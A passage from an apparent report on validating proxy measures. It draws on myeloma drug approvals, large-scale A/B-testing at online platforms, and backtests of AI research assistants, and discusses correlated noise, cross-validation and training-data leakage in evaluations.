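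In August 2026 the FDA used the proxy to approve iberdomide, in combination with two other drugs, for patients who had already had at least one treatment. Among the first 420 patients in the trial, 41% of those taking the combination became free of residual disease, compared with 21% on a standard treatment. These were relapsed patients, the group for which the proxy had the weakest support. *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy* (Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials with 15,304 patients and found a significant trial-level association between the proxy and progression-free survival in newly diagnosed patients but not in relapsed ones.

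Shah, Miandad and colleagues (2026), in *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*, noted another difficulty, which was that longer treatment gave the iberdomide group more opportunity to test negative. A negative test counted whenever it occurred, and patients could stay on iberdomide until their disease progressed, whereas the comparison group stopped one of its drugs after eight cycles. Shah and colleagues thought longer treatment could not explain the whole difference between the groups, but warned that nobody had yet shown a lasting benefit.

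Eight weeks after the approval, the manufacturer announced longer-term results. *Iberdomide Regimen Cuts RRMM Progression Risk by 51%, Trial Finds* (McCormick, 2026) reports that the median time to progression or death was 42 months with iberdomide and 20 months with the standard treatment. The proxy had correctly predicted the direction of the effect. But progression-free survival is itself a proxy for living longer, and BELLINI had shown that the two can diverge. Severe infections were also more common with iberdomide (39% of patients, compared with 22%).

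### The record of accelerated approval

A single success is weak evidence of how often early approvals turn out well. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 cancer indications (uses of a drug for a particular cancer) that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. By the time of the study, 43% had shown a clinical benefit (longer survival or better quality of life), 41% had not, and 15% had no result yet. Among those with a result, about half had shown a benefit.

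The failed trials don't show that half the drugs were useless. A trial can fail because it was too small, or because patients in the comparison group later took the new drug. Richard Pazdur, who directed the FDA's cancer centre, told the FDA meeting that most of the withdrawn myeloma drugs probably had the wrong dose, because their developers had looked for the highest response rate and neglected side effects. The 46 indications also show only one kind of error, because drugs that did poorly on the proxy rarely reached the market. Nobody knows how many of those drugs would have helped patients.

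Regulators and payers often accept proxies with much less evidence than the myeloma measure had. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz reviewed cancer appraisals published between February 2022 and May 2023 by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to fund. Of the 47 they could examine, 18 used proxies, 37 in all. The evidence offered for those 37 was:

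| Best evidence for the proxy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 | 30% |
| Observational studies | 7 | 19% |
| Clinical opinion | 12 | 32% |
| None | 7 | 19% |

Even the 30% overstates the support for these proxies, because a cited randomised trial may not show a strong association. The appraisals reported how strongly the proxy was associated with the outcome in only six cases, and estimated what an effect on the proxy implied for the outcome in only two. NICE recommended 15 of the 18 treatments for routine use and two more for use through a special cancer fund. It also weighed other evidence, so weak support for a proxy does not make those decisions wrong. But companies clearly did not always follow the framework, despite its demanding standards.

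### The case for speed

Waiting for proof also causes deaths, and myeloma is the best argument for accepting some errors. Pazdur told the committee that the FDA had approved 17 drugs for the disease, nearly all through accelerated approval and none because it had been shown to extend life. Used together, the drugs dramatically improved survival. David Mitchell, a committee member with myeloma, said that he got three of the drugs keeping him alive sooner because of accelerated approval. Median survival was perhaps six to eight years when he was diagnosed and is now more than ten.

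Not every disease will have such a history, and the time saved can be modest. Van de Weerdt and colleagues cite an analysis showing that proxies speed up the arrival of new cancer drugs relatively little. Iberdomide was approved only eight weeks before the progression results came out, although reviewing those results would probably have taken months more.

Vasan raised a different problem with slow trials. Breast cancer treatment changes so quickly that by the time a long trial ends, doctors may no longer use the comparison treatment. Even a precise result can then be useless, and the team's three-year verdicts carry the same risk.

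Validation is also slow. Work on the myeloma proxy began in 2009, and the vote came 15 years later. Matthew Maurer, a statistician on the committee, observed that such analyses are always a few years behind because researchers need completed trials, adequate follow-up and then time to assemble the data. Myeloma patients could not have waited for certainty about the proxy.

### What the standard would require of research quality

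The team could soon have level 3 evidence for ratings of research plans, because better plans plausibly lead to better research. It could get level 2 evidence by comparing the ratings of old plans with later verdicts on the projects. Early ratings barely predicted later ones in Si and colleagues' experiment, so even this might be difficult. With both levels of evidence, the ratings would still be no better supported as a proxy than extra heartbeats were before the trial.

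Level 1 evidence would require a set of randomised trials of research assistants, with both ratings and three-year verdicts for each trial. By a standard approximation, the team would need about 15 trials for the whole confidence interval to lie above IQWiG's threshold of 0.85 if the trial-level correlation were 0.95, and about 85 trials if it were 0.90.

Those figures assume that each trial measures its effects almost exactly, which would take many researchers. With 100 in each group, an estimated effect on the success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Suppose the true effects of different assistants vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if ratings predicted those effects perfectly, the R² between the measured effects would be only about 0.33, because most of the variation in the measured effects on success would be noise. With 800 in each group, it would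 be about 0.80. Statistical methods can correct for the noise, but the corrected estimates are less certain. Fifteen trials with 800 in each group would need 24,000 alignment researchers, almost certainly more than the field has.

The trials would also have to involve the same class of treatment. An assistant that edits plans may differ from one that chooses projects as much as a statin differs from a fibrate, and revisions could change an assistant from one kind to the other within a year. Evidence from old versions would then provide weaker support for using the same ratings to judge new ones.

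Accelerated approval is a more realistic model, in which the team acts on a moderately good proxy and checks the true outcome later. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA can withdraw a drug that patients are still taking if a confirmatory trial fails, whereas the team will usually have replaced a version of its tool by the time that version's outcomes arrive. Those outcomes would mainly help the team learn whether its proxies can be trusted.

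This makes verdicts worth collecting even from trials too small to give a clear answer on their own. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) similarly urge medical trial teams to consider recording the true outcome even when a trial has too few patients to measure an effect on it, because the data can help validate the proxy and may reveal harm. Each of the team's trials would add one point to the trial-level comparison, provided the team also publishes the trials in which the assistant made no difference. The FDA noted that including unsuccessful trials makes the estimate of a trial-level association more accurate. Without them, the team would be studying its proxy only in trials where the assistant had helped.

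## Learning from a portfolio of past product experiments

Online platforms run more experiments than medicine or alignment research can. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 a year. In each experiment, called an A/B test, the company gives a random group of users a changed version of its product and compares them with users of the existing version. A typical test lasts three days to three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

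A company can check a proxy using past tests that ran long enough to show a longer-term outcome. It works out what it would have decided in each test from the early data alone, then counts how often the later data would have changed the decision.

### Two weeks of data for a two-month outcome

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, made this check at the streaming service Netflix. The tests compared algorithms that personalise the service for each member, and had 1,098 arms, or groups of members given the same version. The long-run outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days, which they predicted from the same measure on each of the first 14 days. Early values of the outcome used as a proxy are called autosurrogates. They fitted the prediction model either to the same members' data from before the test or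 to another test in the same product area.

They then supposed that Netflix would launch any version with a statistically significant benefit. The 14-day prediction and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions with a significant predicted benefit, 79% also had a significant measured benefit at 63 days (the precision). The prediction showed a significant benefit for 65% of the versions that had one at 63 days (the recall). For every 100 versions that met the launch rule at 63 days, Netflix would therefore have launched 65 by using the prediction, plus about 17 others that did not meet it. It would never have launched a version that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

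Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing probably makes up for missing a third of the good versions. At 65% recall, a company needs about 1.5 times as many tests to find the same number of good versions. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks would let it run up to four times as many. Their argument depends on the additional ideas being as good as the current ones, the benefits of different changes adding up, and extra tests costing very little.

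This argument is weaker for the team. Shorter tests free Netflix members for other tests, but the team's researchers can join another trial when their six-month projects end, even if the team waits for the three-year results. Deciding early would let the team improve its assistant sooner, but it wouldn't let the team run more trials.

The 95% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day data in the roughly 79% of arms that showed no significant effect at 63 days. The figure also seems slightly too high. The 14-day predictions showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, 7.5 percentage points more than the 63-day data, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of arms and agreed on at most 92.5%. Precision and recall are more informative because they leave out the arms that both methods found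 to have no benefit.

The 63-day outcome was also easy to predict because it included the 14 days used for the prediction, which make up 22% of the period. The first six quarters overlapped with the outcome in a similar way in the Californian employment study. Chance differences between groups also make the 14-day and 63-day results more likely to agree. If one group happens to contain keener viewers, its figures will be high at both points, whatever the new version does. The "long-term" outcome covered only two months, so a change that took a year to drive members away could have passed both checks.

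### Simple proxies and similar changes

In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues described a workshop where platform experts broadly agreed that an autosurrogate is often hard to beat. The only public evidence that Sigerson and colleagues cite for this view is the Netflix study. The experts mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is an easier test than estimating the size of an effect. They also preferred simple proxies for a practical reason: people who decide on launches want to know why an index has moved, and they lose trust in it if nobody can tell them.

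The experts listed several cases in which autosurrogates do badly:

- The outcome has no short-run version. A one-week test cannot show how many people use a service at least once a month.
- The outcome is a rare event, such as booking a trip.
- The company can raise revenue now by making people use the product less.
- The product is new, or the change to it is radical.

An index with several components can help in these cases, but the experts generally thought it works only for the class of changes it was learned from. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to how the company ranks content. It can also go out of date as the company starts trying different kinds of notification. At least one participant, however, thought broader measures carry over between classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that two changes belong to the same class if they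 affect users through the same mechanism.

The experts also preferred to learn an index from experiments rather than from ordinary user records. An index fitted to records, as in the method of Athey and colleagues, gets its weights from differences between people, while one fitted to experiments uses the trial-level association, so each past experiment counts as a single data point. Sigerson and colleagues mention a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which several methods that relied on ordinary records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

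Few platforms have enough long experiments to learn this way, although they run thousands of short ones. The long experiments are also unrepresentative, because teams tend to stop an ordinary test early if the effect is very large in either direction and to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Tests of clearly bad changes end soonest, so a company knows less about whether its proxies detect harm than about whether they detect benefit.

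### When noise looks like evidence

Experiments can also make a useless proxy look good. Suppose a company runs many placebo experiments, in which both groups receive the same product. Every true effect is zero, but the groups still differ slightly by chance. A group that happens to contain more keen users will click more, and more of its members will keep their subscriptions.

If the two metrics are equally variable and correlate at 0.5 across users, the chance differences between groups will also correlate at 0.5. An analyst who plots the differences in subscriptions against the differences in clicks will find a slope of 0.5, as if each extra unit of clicks brought half a unit of subscriptions, although the experiments changed neither. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error. Running more placebo experiments would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

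Most real experiments contain both effects and noise. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that the covariance of the measured effects is the covariance of the true effects plus that of the noise. It follows that the measured slope is a weighted average:

Measured slope = *s* × true slope + (1 − *s*) × noise slope

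Here *s* is the share of the variation in the proxy's measured effects that comes from real effects. If the true slope is 0.1 and the noise slope is 0.5, the analyst will find:

| Share of variation that is real | Measured slope |
|---|---|
| 0% (placebo experiments) | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

Moving from 50% to 80% takes four times as many users in each experiment.

These errors are large in practice. Bibaut and colleagues examined 96 comparisons between versions at Netflix. When they cut each experiment to a million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in 307 tests of a recommendation system, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. The measured slope can even have the wrong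 sign. For example, clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases, but the measured slope can be positive if people who click more also buy more.

The team's trials would be especially vulnerable because they are small. Suppose assistants vary in their effects on the share of plans rated "good" and the share of successful projects, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for each effect, and that the two effects are unrelated. With 100 researchers in each group, chance adds noise to both measured effects, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Suppose also that the two measures correlate at 0.4 between researchers, because able researchers tend to do better on both. The measured effects would then correlate at about 0.27 across trials, and the team could mistake this for trial-level evidence that ratings predict success.

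### Removing the shared noise

Sigerson and colleagues describe six remedies. Three reduce the noise or avoid the noisiest data, but each has a drawback. A company can run larger experiments, but these leave fewer users for other experiments. It can drop the noisiest proxies, but one of them may reflect an important way that changes affect the outcome. It can also learn only from the experiments with the strongest effects, but those are outliers, and small changes may not follow the same pattern.

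A fourth remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Companies can measure how two metrics vary together among millions of users, so they know the noise covariance quite accurately. At Netflix, subtracting it reduced the typical error in the estimated covariance by about 63%. However, Bibaut and colleagues measured that error against the corrected estimate from the full-size experiments. Their test therefore shows that the correction brings estimates from small experiments closer to those from large ones, but it doesn't show that the estimates from large experiments are accurate.

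The simplest version of subtraction assumes that the noise covariance is the same in every experiment. When it differs, Bibaut and colleagues suggest pairing each user's data with the average effect among all the other users in the experiment, so that no user's noise enters both parts of a pair. This takes a lot of computing power on a platform with millions of users, but would take little for a trial of 200 researchers.

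The fifth remedy is to randomly split the people in each experiment into two halves, each containing treated and untreated people. The analyst estimates the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. Both halves test the same change to the product, but a chance surplus of keen users in one half doesn't affect the estimate from the other. In the placebo experiments, the slope would fall from 0.5 to about zero.

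Noise in the proxy still pulls a real slope towards zero after splitting. The analyst can correct for this by measuring how closely the effects on the proxy in one half match those in the other. Splitting also makes the estimates less precise, because each half has fewer people.

Splitting sometimes shows that there was little to correct. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) found almost the same slope with and without splitting in 15 Netflix tests, which typically had about five million members in each arm.

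### Choosing between proxies

An accurate estimate of each proxy's quality doesn't always help in choosing the best one. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, gives an example with two proxies whose true covariances with the outcome are 1.0 and 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second, so the measured values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the right values on average, but shrinks the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2. The random error from having few experiments stays the same, so the analyst would need sixteen times as many experiments to pick the better proxy as reliably as before.

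This happens only if the better proxies also share more noise with the outcome. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, checked this on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies. The outcome was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. Provenzano ranked the proxies by how much noise they shared with the outcome, and again by how well their effects in one half of the customers matched the outcome's effects in the other half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.65.

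In simulations based on this archive, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of proxy pairs correctly. Fully removing the shared noise reduced this to 64%, while a milder correction that left the shared noise in place reached 85%. When Provenzano rebuilt the simulation without shared noise, the uncorrected method fell to 60%, behind most of the corrections. On real experiments that Provenzano had held back, the methods ranked in much the same order as in the simulation, although no single difference was statistically significant.

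The finding comes from one archive, and the 69 proxies were mostly combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with a confidence interval that included zero. The leukaemia proxy is a counterexample, because its individual-level association was strong but its trial-level association was weak. Leaving in the shared noise would have made that proxy look much better than it was. Even a correct ranking can't show whether the best proxy is good enough to use.

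The best choice also depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

Quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Suppose ρ is 0.9 for early replication and 0.5 for plan ratings. Suppose also that in a small trial, the noise variance is 8 times the variance of true effects for replication, but only 0.56 times for ratings. Ratings would then be the better proxy, with a quality of 0.40 against 0.30. In a trial with 16 times as many researchers, replication would be better, at 0.73 against 0.49.

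Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same trade-off in their 307 tests, scoring each metric on a scale that rewards agreement with the long-term outcome and penalises contradiction. One metric changed significantly in 37% of tests but scored 0.22, while another changed significantly in 6% but scored 0.61. A combination of metrics, weighted according to the size of each test, changed significantly in 18% of tests and scored 0.67. An older combination with fixed weights changed significantly as often but scored 0.61.

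### Testing the decision rule

The sixth remedy is to evaluate the decisions a proxy leads to, rather than how the proxy relates to the outcome. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) ask how much the outcome would have improved if a company had decided all its past tests by a particular rule, such as "launch the version with the largest significant gain in clicks".

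Adding up the measured gains of every version the rule would have launched exaggerates the rule's benefit, because rules tend to pick versions that were lucky, a problem known as the winner's curse. It also favours proxies that share noise with the outcome, since the luck that raised clicks usually raised the outcome as well. In Provenzano's archive, the uncorrected method's score rose from 0.25 to 0.56 when data from the same customers was used both to make the decision and to measure its success.

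Chou and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation:

1. Randomly divide the users in each past experiment into, say, ten groups.
2. Apply the rule to nine of the groups to choose a version.
3. Measure the outcome for that version in the tenth group.
4. Repeat until each group has served as the tenth, then average the results.

The estimates are usually slightly too low because the rule uses only nine-tenths of the data. Using more groups reduces this error.

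They used the method to compare three rules on 123 past tests at Netflix. The first rule launched the version with the largest significant gain in the existing proxy, and the second did the same with a new proxy. The third launched the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, as long as either proxy showed a significant gain. The simple calculation put the third rule far ahead of the second, but cross-validation showed they were about equal. Under cross-validation, the third rule would have improved the outcome by an estimated 33% more than the first, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

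Those p-values leave a real possibility that the gain was due to chance. Netflix adopted the rule anyway, because the potential gain was large and the change was easy to make. This seems sensible, since the company can easily replace the rule.

An imperfect proxy can still mislead in a large experiment. Chou simulated product versions that had no effect on the outcome and found that a rule based only on the proxy launched more of them as the experiments grew, because larger experiments can detect smaller changes in the proxy, including changes unrelated to the outcome. Chou therefore combines the proxy with the outcome and gives the outcome more weight in larger tests. In the 15 Netflix tests, the proxy's weight in the best combination was 52% with five million members in each arm, but only about 10% with 25 million.

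Both methods need tests with measured outcomes, so the team has to wait three years for the verdicts on each trial.

### What a maker of research tools would need

To learn an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components. This is a bare minimum. Suppose the team wants weights for replication and expert ratings, and has verdicts from two trials:

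| | Rise in replication | Rise in plans rated in top half | Rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 10 points | 20 points | 5 points |
| Trial 2 | 10 points | 10 points | 4 points |

The only weights that fit these results exactly are 0.30 for replication and 0.10 for ratings. But with 100 researchers in each group, chance could easily have raised the second trial's result from 4 points to 11. The weights would then have been 1.70 and −0.60, and the team would have concluded that higher ratings predict worse outcomes.

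The number of experiments can also be misleading. Provenzano calculated that, for a typical proxy, the 262 experiments in the archive provided only as much information as about ten equally informative ones, because a few with unusually large measured effects dominated.

The team has considered six short-term measures, so an index of all six would need at least six trials. If the team ran one trial every six months with the same 200 researchers, the last verdicts would arrive five and a half years after the first trial began. All six trials would also have to test the same class of assistant, which would be hard to guarantee while the team kept revising the assistant.

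A portfolio has to include assistants that differ in how much they help, and preferably some that do harm. Dividing one large trial into pieces would not provide this variety. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) divided a public dataset on online advertising, with 14 million observations, into 50 "experiments". Early measures led to the right launch decision in all 50, but so would launching everything, because every piece tested the same advertising. Several organisations could build such a portfolio sooner by pooling their trials, if they used the same short-term measures and definition of success.

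A company with too few experiments can use an autosurrogate instead, meaning an early measurement of the same outcome, but it is hard to find one for research quality. Viewing on day 14 is the same behaviour as viewing on day 63, and it counts towards the total. A research project has only a plan at six weeks, and at six months hardly anyone has had time to test or use its result. The team could ask the judges the same two questions at six months, but their answers would mostly be forecasts, much like the early scores that proved a poor guide in Si and colleagues' experiment.

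The judges' second question, asked after one year, may be the closest thing to an autosurrogate. If someone outside the project has already made a better decision because of it, the project has met half the definition of success, and that decision will still count at three years unless the claim turns out to be wrong. This measure would miss work that others take up later, and the team would have revised the assistant eight times before getting the answer.

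## Backtesting on research whose outcome is known

A backtest lets the team evaluate its assistant without waiting for the outcomes of new trials. The team gives the assistant a past decision whose outcome is known, with only the information researchers had at the time, and compares its answer with what happened later.

Suppose the team has three-year verdicts on 400 alignment projects that began in 2023. A backtest would take four steps:

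1. Freeze the literature at the end of 2022, and stop any search tool the assistant uses at the same date.
2. Show the assistant the original plans without their results.
3. Ask it to pick the better of two plans, predict a result, or propose projects of its own.
4. Score its answers against the verdicts or the research that followed.

The team could run such a test on every new version within a day. The hard parts are making sure that the assistant doesn't already have the answers and deciding what counts as a correct answer.

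### Matching proposals to later papers

An assistant's own proposals are hard to score because nobody carried out exactly those projects, so some evaluators look for later papers that resemble them. In *HINDSIGHT* (2026), Jiang set a literature cutoff of June 2023 and had a language model write 200 research ideas on ten AI topics, including alignment. For half of the ideas, the model started from a paper and could search the earlier literature, while for the rest it had only the name of the topic. Jiang used a language model trained on scientific papers to search 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for those closest in meaning to each idea. Each idea received the score of its best match, based 60% on citations and 40% on whether the paper appeared at a leading conference. Ideas without a match scored zero.

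Ideas written with the literature averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the rest, and 81% of them matched at least one paper, compared with 42% of the rest. An AI judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with the literature, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for alignment that matched no paper.

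Jiang infers that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound original. Si and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because a truly original idea is also less likely to resemble a paper someone else was about to write. The score is also a crude measure of impact. The median idea written with access to the literature scored 0.403, almost exactly what a little-cited paper gets for appearing at a leading conference, so the test may mostly have measured whether any similar paper was accepted at such a conference.

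In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a human baseline. They gave six language models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, and the models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from it. They compared these with 11,566 papers that people published in those areas between January and August 2026. A language model summarised each proposal and paper in five parts, including its problem, approach and research plan. Another model judged which parts of each paper also appeared in the most similar proposals, and rarer matches counted for more. To get the human baseline, they scored the papers against one another.

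On average, the proposals reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. They shared a paper's problem or motivation far more often than its approach or plan. The comparison favoured the papers somewhat, since someone publishing in August could read work from earlier in the year and the models could not. Each set also had only 300 proposals, compared with more than a thousand papers, but a wide gap remained when some of the sets were enlarged to match the human set.

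Matching also rewards conformity. An assistant that proposed an important experiment the whole field had neglected would score zero. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals that matched no paper averaged 47, those that matched one averaged 54, and the papers averaged 71. This suggests that most unmatched proposals were weak rather than overlooked. However, the reviewers were predicting success, a task that Si and colleagues' reviewers did badly. Zhong's reviewers also guessed that an AI had written the proposal in 86% of their reviews of AI work, so the blinding was poor. The papers had a further advantage because failed projects are less likely to become papers.

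Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the largest number of human ideas but received the lowest ratings from reviewers, so a good match did not guarantee quality either.

In July 2026, researchers informally tried a narrower version of this design on four AI safety papers. They showed seven models each paper's main finding, hid the follow-up experiments, and asked for up to 64 proposals. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The five they missed concerned a training technique that the main finding did not obviously suggest. The models may have lacked imagination, or the paper may simply have had several reasonable next steps, since some of the unmatched proposals also looked sensible. The test had no human baseline, so we don't know how many of the experiments an alignment researcher would have predicted.

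### Predicting results before anyone runs the experiment

Matching cannot show how a proposal would have turned out. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) avoided this problem by having every proposed experiment attempted. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once working alone and once as a team. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a passing threshold for each, estimated the probability that the result would pass, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. This is strictly a forecast rather than a backtest, because the outcomes did not exist when the models made their choices. For the same reason, the models could not have remembered the results.

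Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the result passes and 0 if it doesn't. The models scored 0.192, which is better (lower) than the 0.240 for a rule that always gave the pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments, was about as accurate, so the reading and searching done to design the experiments had not measurably improved the forecasts.

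The experiment a model ranked first was also the one that AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the model had written first did about as well. The ranking's estimated advantage over that method was 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15.

Whether an experiment passed also depended on how strict its threshold was. For one paper, four sets of experiments included much the same test, and reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three used a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth used 8 and failed. Counting passes would therefore reward a tool for making easy predictions.

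Kanke had no human baseline. AI models made all the judgments of value, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. The experiments were limited to 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, and running every option would take far more resources for six-month projects.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the numerical scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, given each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Always predicting the previous score gave an average error of 0.608, on a scale that adjusts for how much scores usually changed. Rerunning some of the experiments suggested that random variation would leave even a perfect predictor with an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors.

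Jaffe and Sherburn created TasteVal's tasks from scratch and have not released them, which makes memorisation unlikely. The main test, which measures how efficiently models design experiments, also has a human baseline. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, 24 experts in all, and the best attempt on each was used for comparison. But every task came with a quick and accurate score, which alignment researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

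### Forks in recorded work

Old records sometimes show how two options for the same decision turned out. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in thousands of recorded attempts by AI agents at software and AI research tasks. In some cases, two attempts at the same task took different directions and one did better. In others, an agent tried one approach, failed, and recovered with another within a single attempt.

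In one research task, an agent had to repair a language model with a damaged table of word representations. One attempt retrained the table and reduced the model's error measure to 7.4. Another rescaled the table's values and only reduced it to 10.1. Pan and colleagues show a model the record up to the point where the attempts diverge, then ask it to choose a direction.

A language model proposed 4,657 candidate forks, and 502 passed the checks. Pan and colleagues removed questions that all four AI judges could answer from the wording alone, and questions where any judge disagreed with the recorded answer after seeing everything. Two people reviewed 100 of the remaining questions with summaries of the outcomes, and agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of the 172 cases where they expressed a preference. This confirms the recorded answers but doesn't show how well people would have chosen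 in advance.

Models saw each pair of options twice, once in each order, and got credit only if they picked the better direction both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. On average, the models scored 62% when a decisive fact was visible in the record, but 21% when the evidence appeared after substantial further work. Pan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning for two models, which made almost no difference.

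The result for late evidence matters most to the team, since its own evidence arrives years late. But the test may make ordinary decisions look harder than they are, because the filters removed nearly nine in ten candidates, including the most obvious ones. Each fork also compares single attempts, so a better direction could lose through bad luck or poor execution. The team could look for similar forks among its 400 projects, such as two groups that tackled the same problem in different ways. However, human groups also differ in skill and funding.

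### When the model already knows the answer

The training data of a language model trained on text from 2026 may include the outcome of a 2023 project. A high score could then reflect memory rather than judgment, a problem called leakage. Jiang's test is exposed to it because the literature stopped in June 2023 but the model's training data ran until December, so that data may include some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Those six months create a risk of leakage, although Jiang treats them as a safety margin. Both sets of ideas came from the same model, so leakage is more likely to have raised both scores than to explain the difference between them.

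Search tools can also reveal the answer. FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, points out that a forecaster researching a past election on today's web will immediately find out who won. The evaluator needs a stored copy of the web from before the vote.

*BioStudyBench* (2026) cites evidence that models use later knowledge even when told to ignore it. Its tasks come only from papers that became public after the training data of every tested model ended, and it excluded 95 candidates because an earlier version was already online. *Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test that hides the target paper and replaces the labels on its references with anonymous ones. *ForeSci* (2026) describes a check for answers that mention things that did not yet exist. Neither method can show what a model learned in training.

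Asking a model about its memory doesn't work well either. In the July test on safety papers, two of the weaker models reported recognising one paper. A commenter pointed out that one of them was released before the paper, so its memory was almost certainly invented. The researchers then asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. For one paper, three models named four of the five authors, but they could have guessed the names from the same group's earlier work. The commenter doubted that any model had memorised any of the papers, and suggested asking for details of the findings instead. An evaluator could compare the answers with guesses from a model too old to have read the paper. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports 50 such queries, in which no model recognised a recent paper, but treats this as a screening check rather than proof.

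Another common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a drop in scores on later events does not prove leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers arrived after the training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern evaluators usually read as leakage. Models know more about times close to the end of their training data, and the older questions were nearer to it. Similar scores before and after that date don't rule out leakage either. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports hit rates for GPT-4.1 of 74% in periods it might have read about and 73% in later ones, but the periods also differed in other ways that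 could have hidden the effect of leakage.

Even a faint memory can inflate a score a good deal. Zhang and Stadie suppose that leakage pulls an honest forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true answer. The share of the squared error that disappears is then:

*w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model that doesn't know the outcome would give a project a 40% chance of success, and the project succeeds. The squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which gives the model three-quarters of the improvement it would get from being certain. Leaked information inflates scores most for outcomes that surprised people and received a lot of coverage. In alignment research, those are probably the cases evaluators would most like to include.

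The team can estimate leakage with a second model whose training data ended before any of the outcomes. Suppose the assistant's squared error is 0.12 on projects whose outcomes it might have read about and 0.20 on later ones, while the older model's error rises from 0.18 to 0.22 on the same two sets. The older model cannot have memorised any of the outcomes, so its rise of 0.04 reflects other differences between the sets. The assistant's error rises by 0.08, and the extra 0.04 is the estimated effect of leakage. This assumes that, without leakage, both models' errors would have risen by the same amount, which may be false if the older model is much weaker.

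### Models with an early cutoff

A model trained without any later text would avoid the problem entirely. Forethought suggests training language models with strict historical cutoffs, so that developers can test forecasting methods on questions whose answers aren't in the training data. Several small models of this kind already exist. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family with one model for each year from 2013 to 2024. In a test on stock returns, access to later data produced a statistically significant gain. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on text from before the First World War and tested on 2,344 historical events to check its knowledge cutoff.

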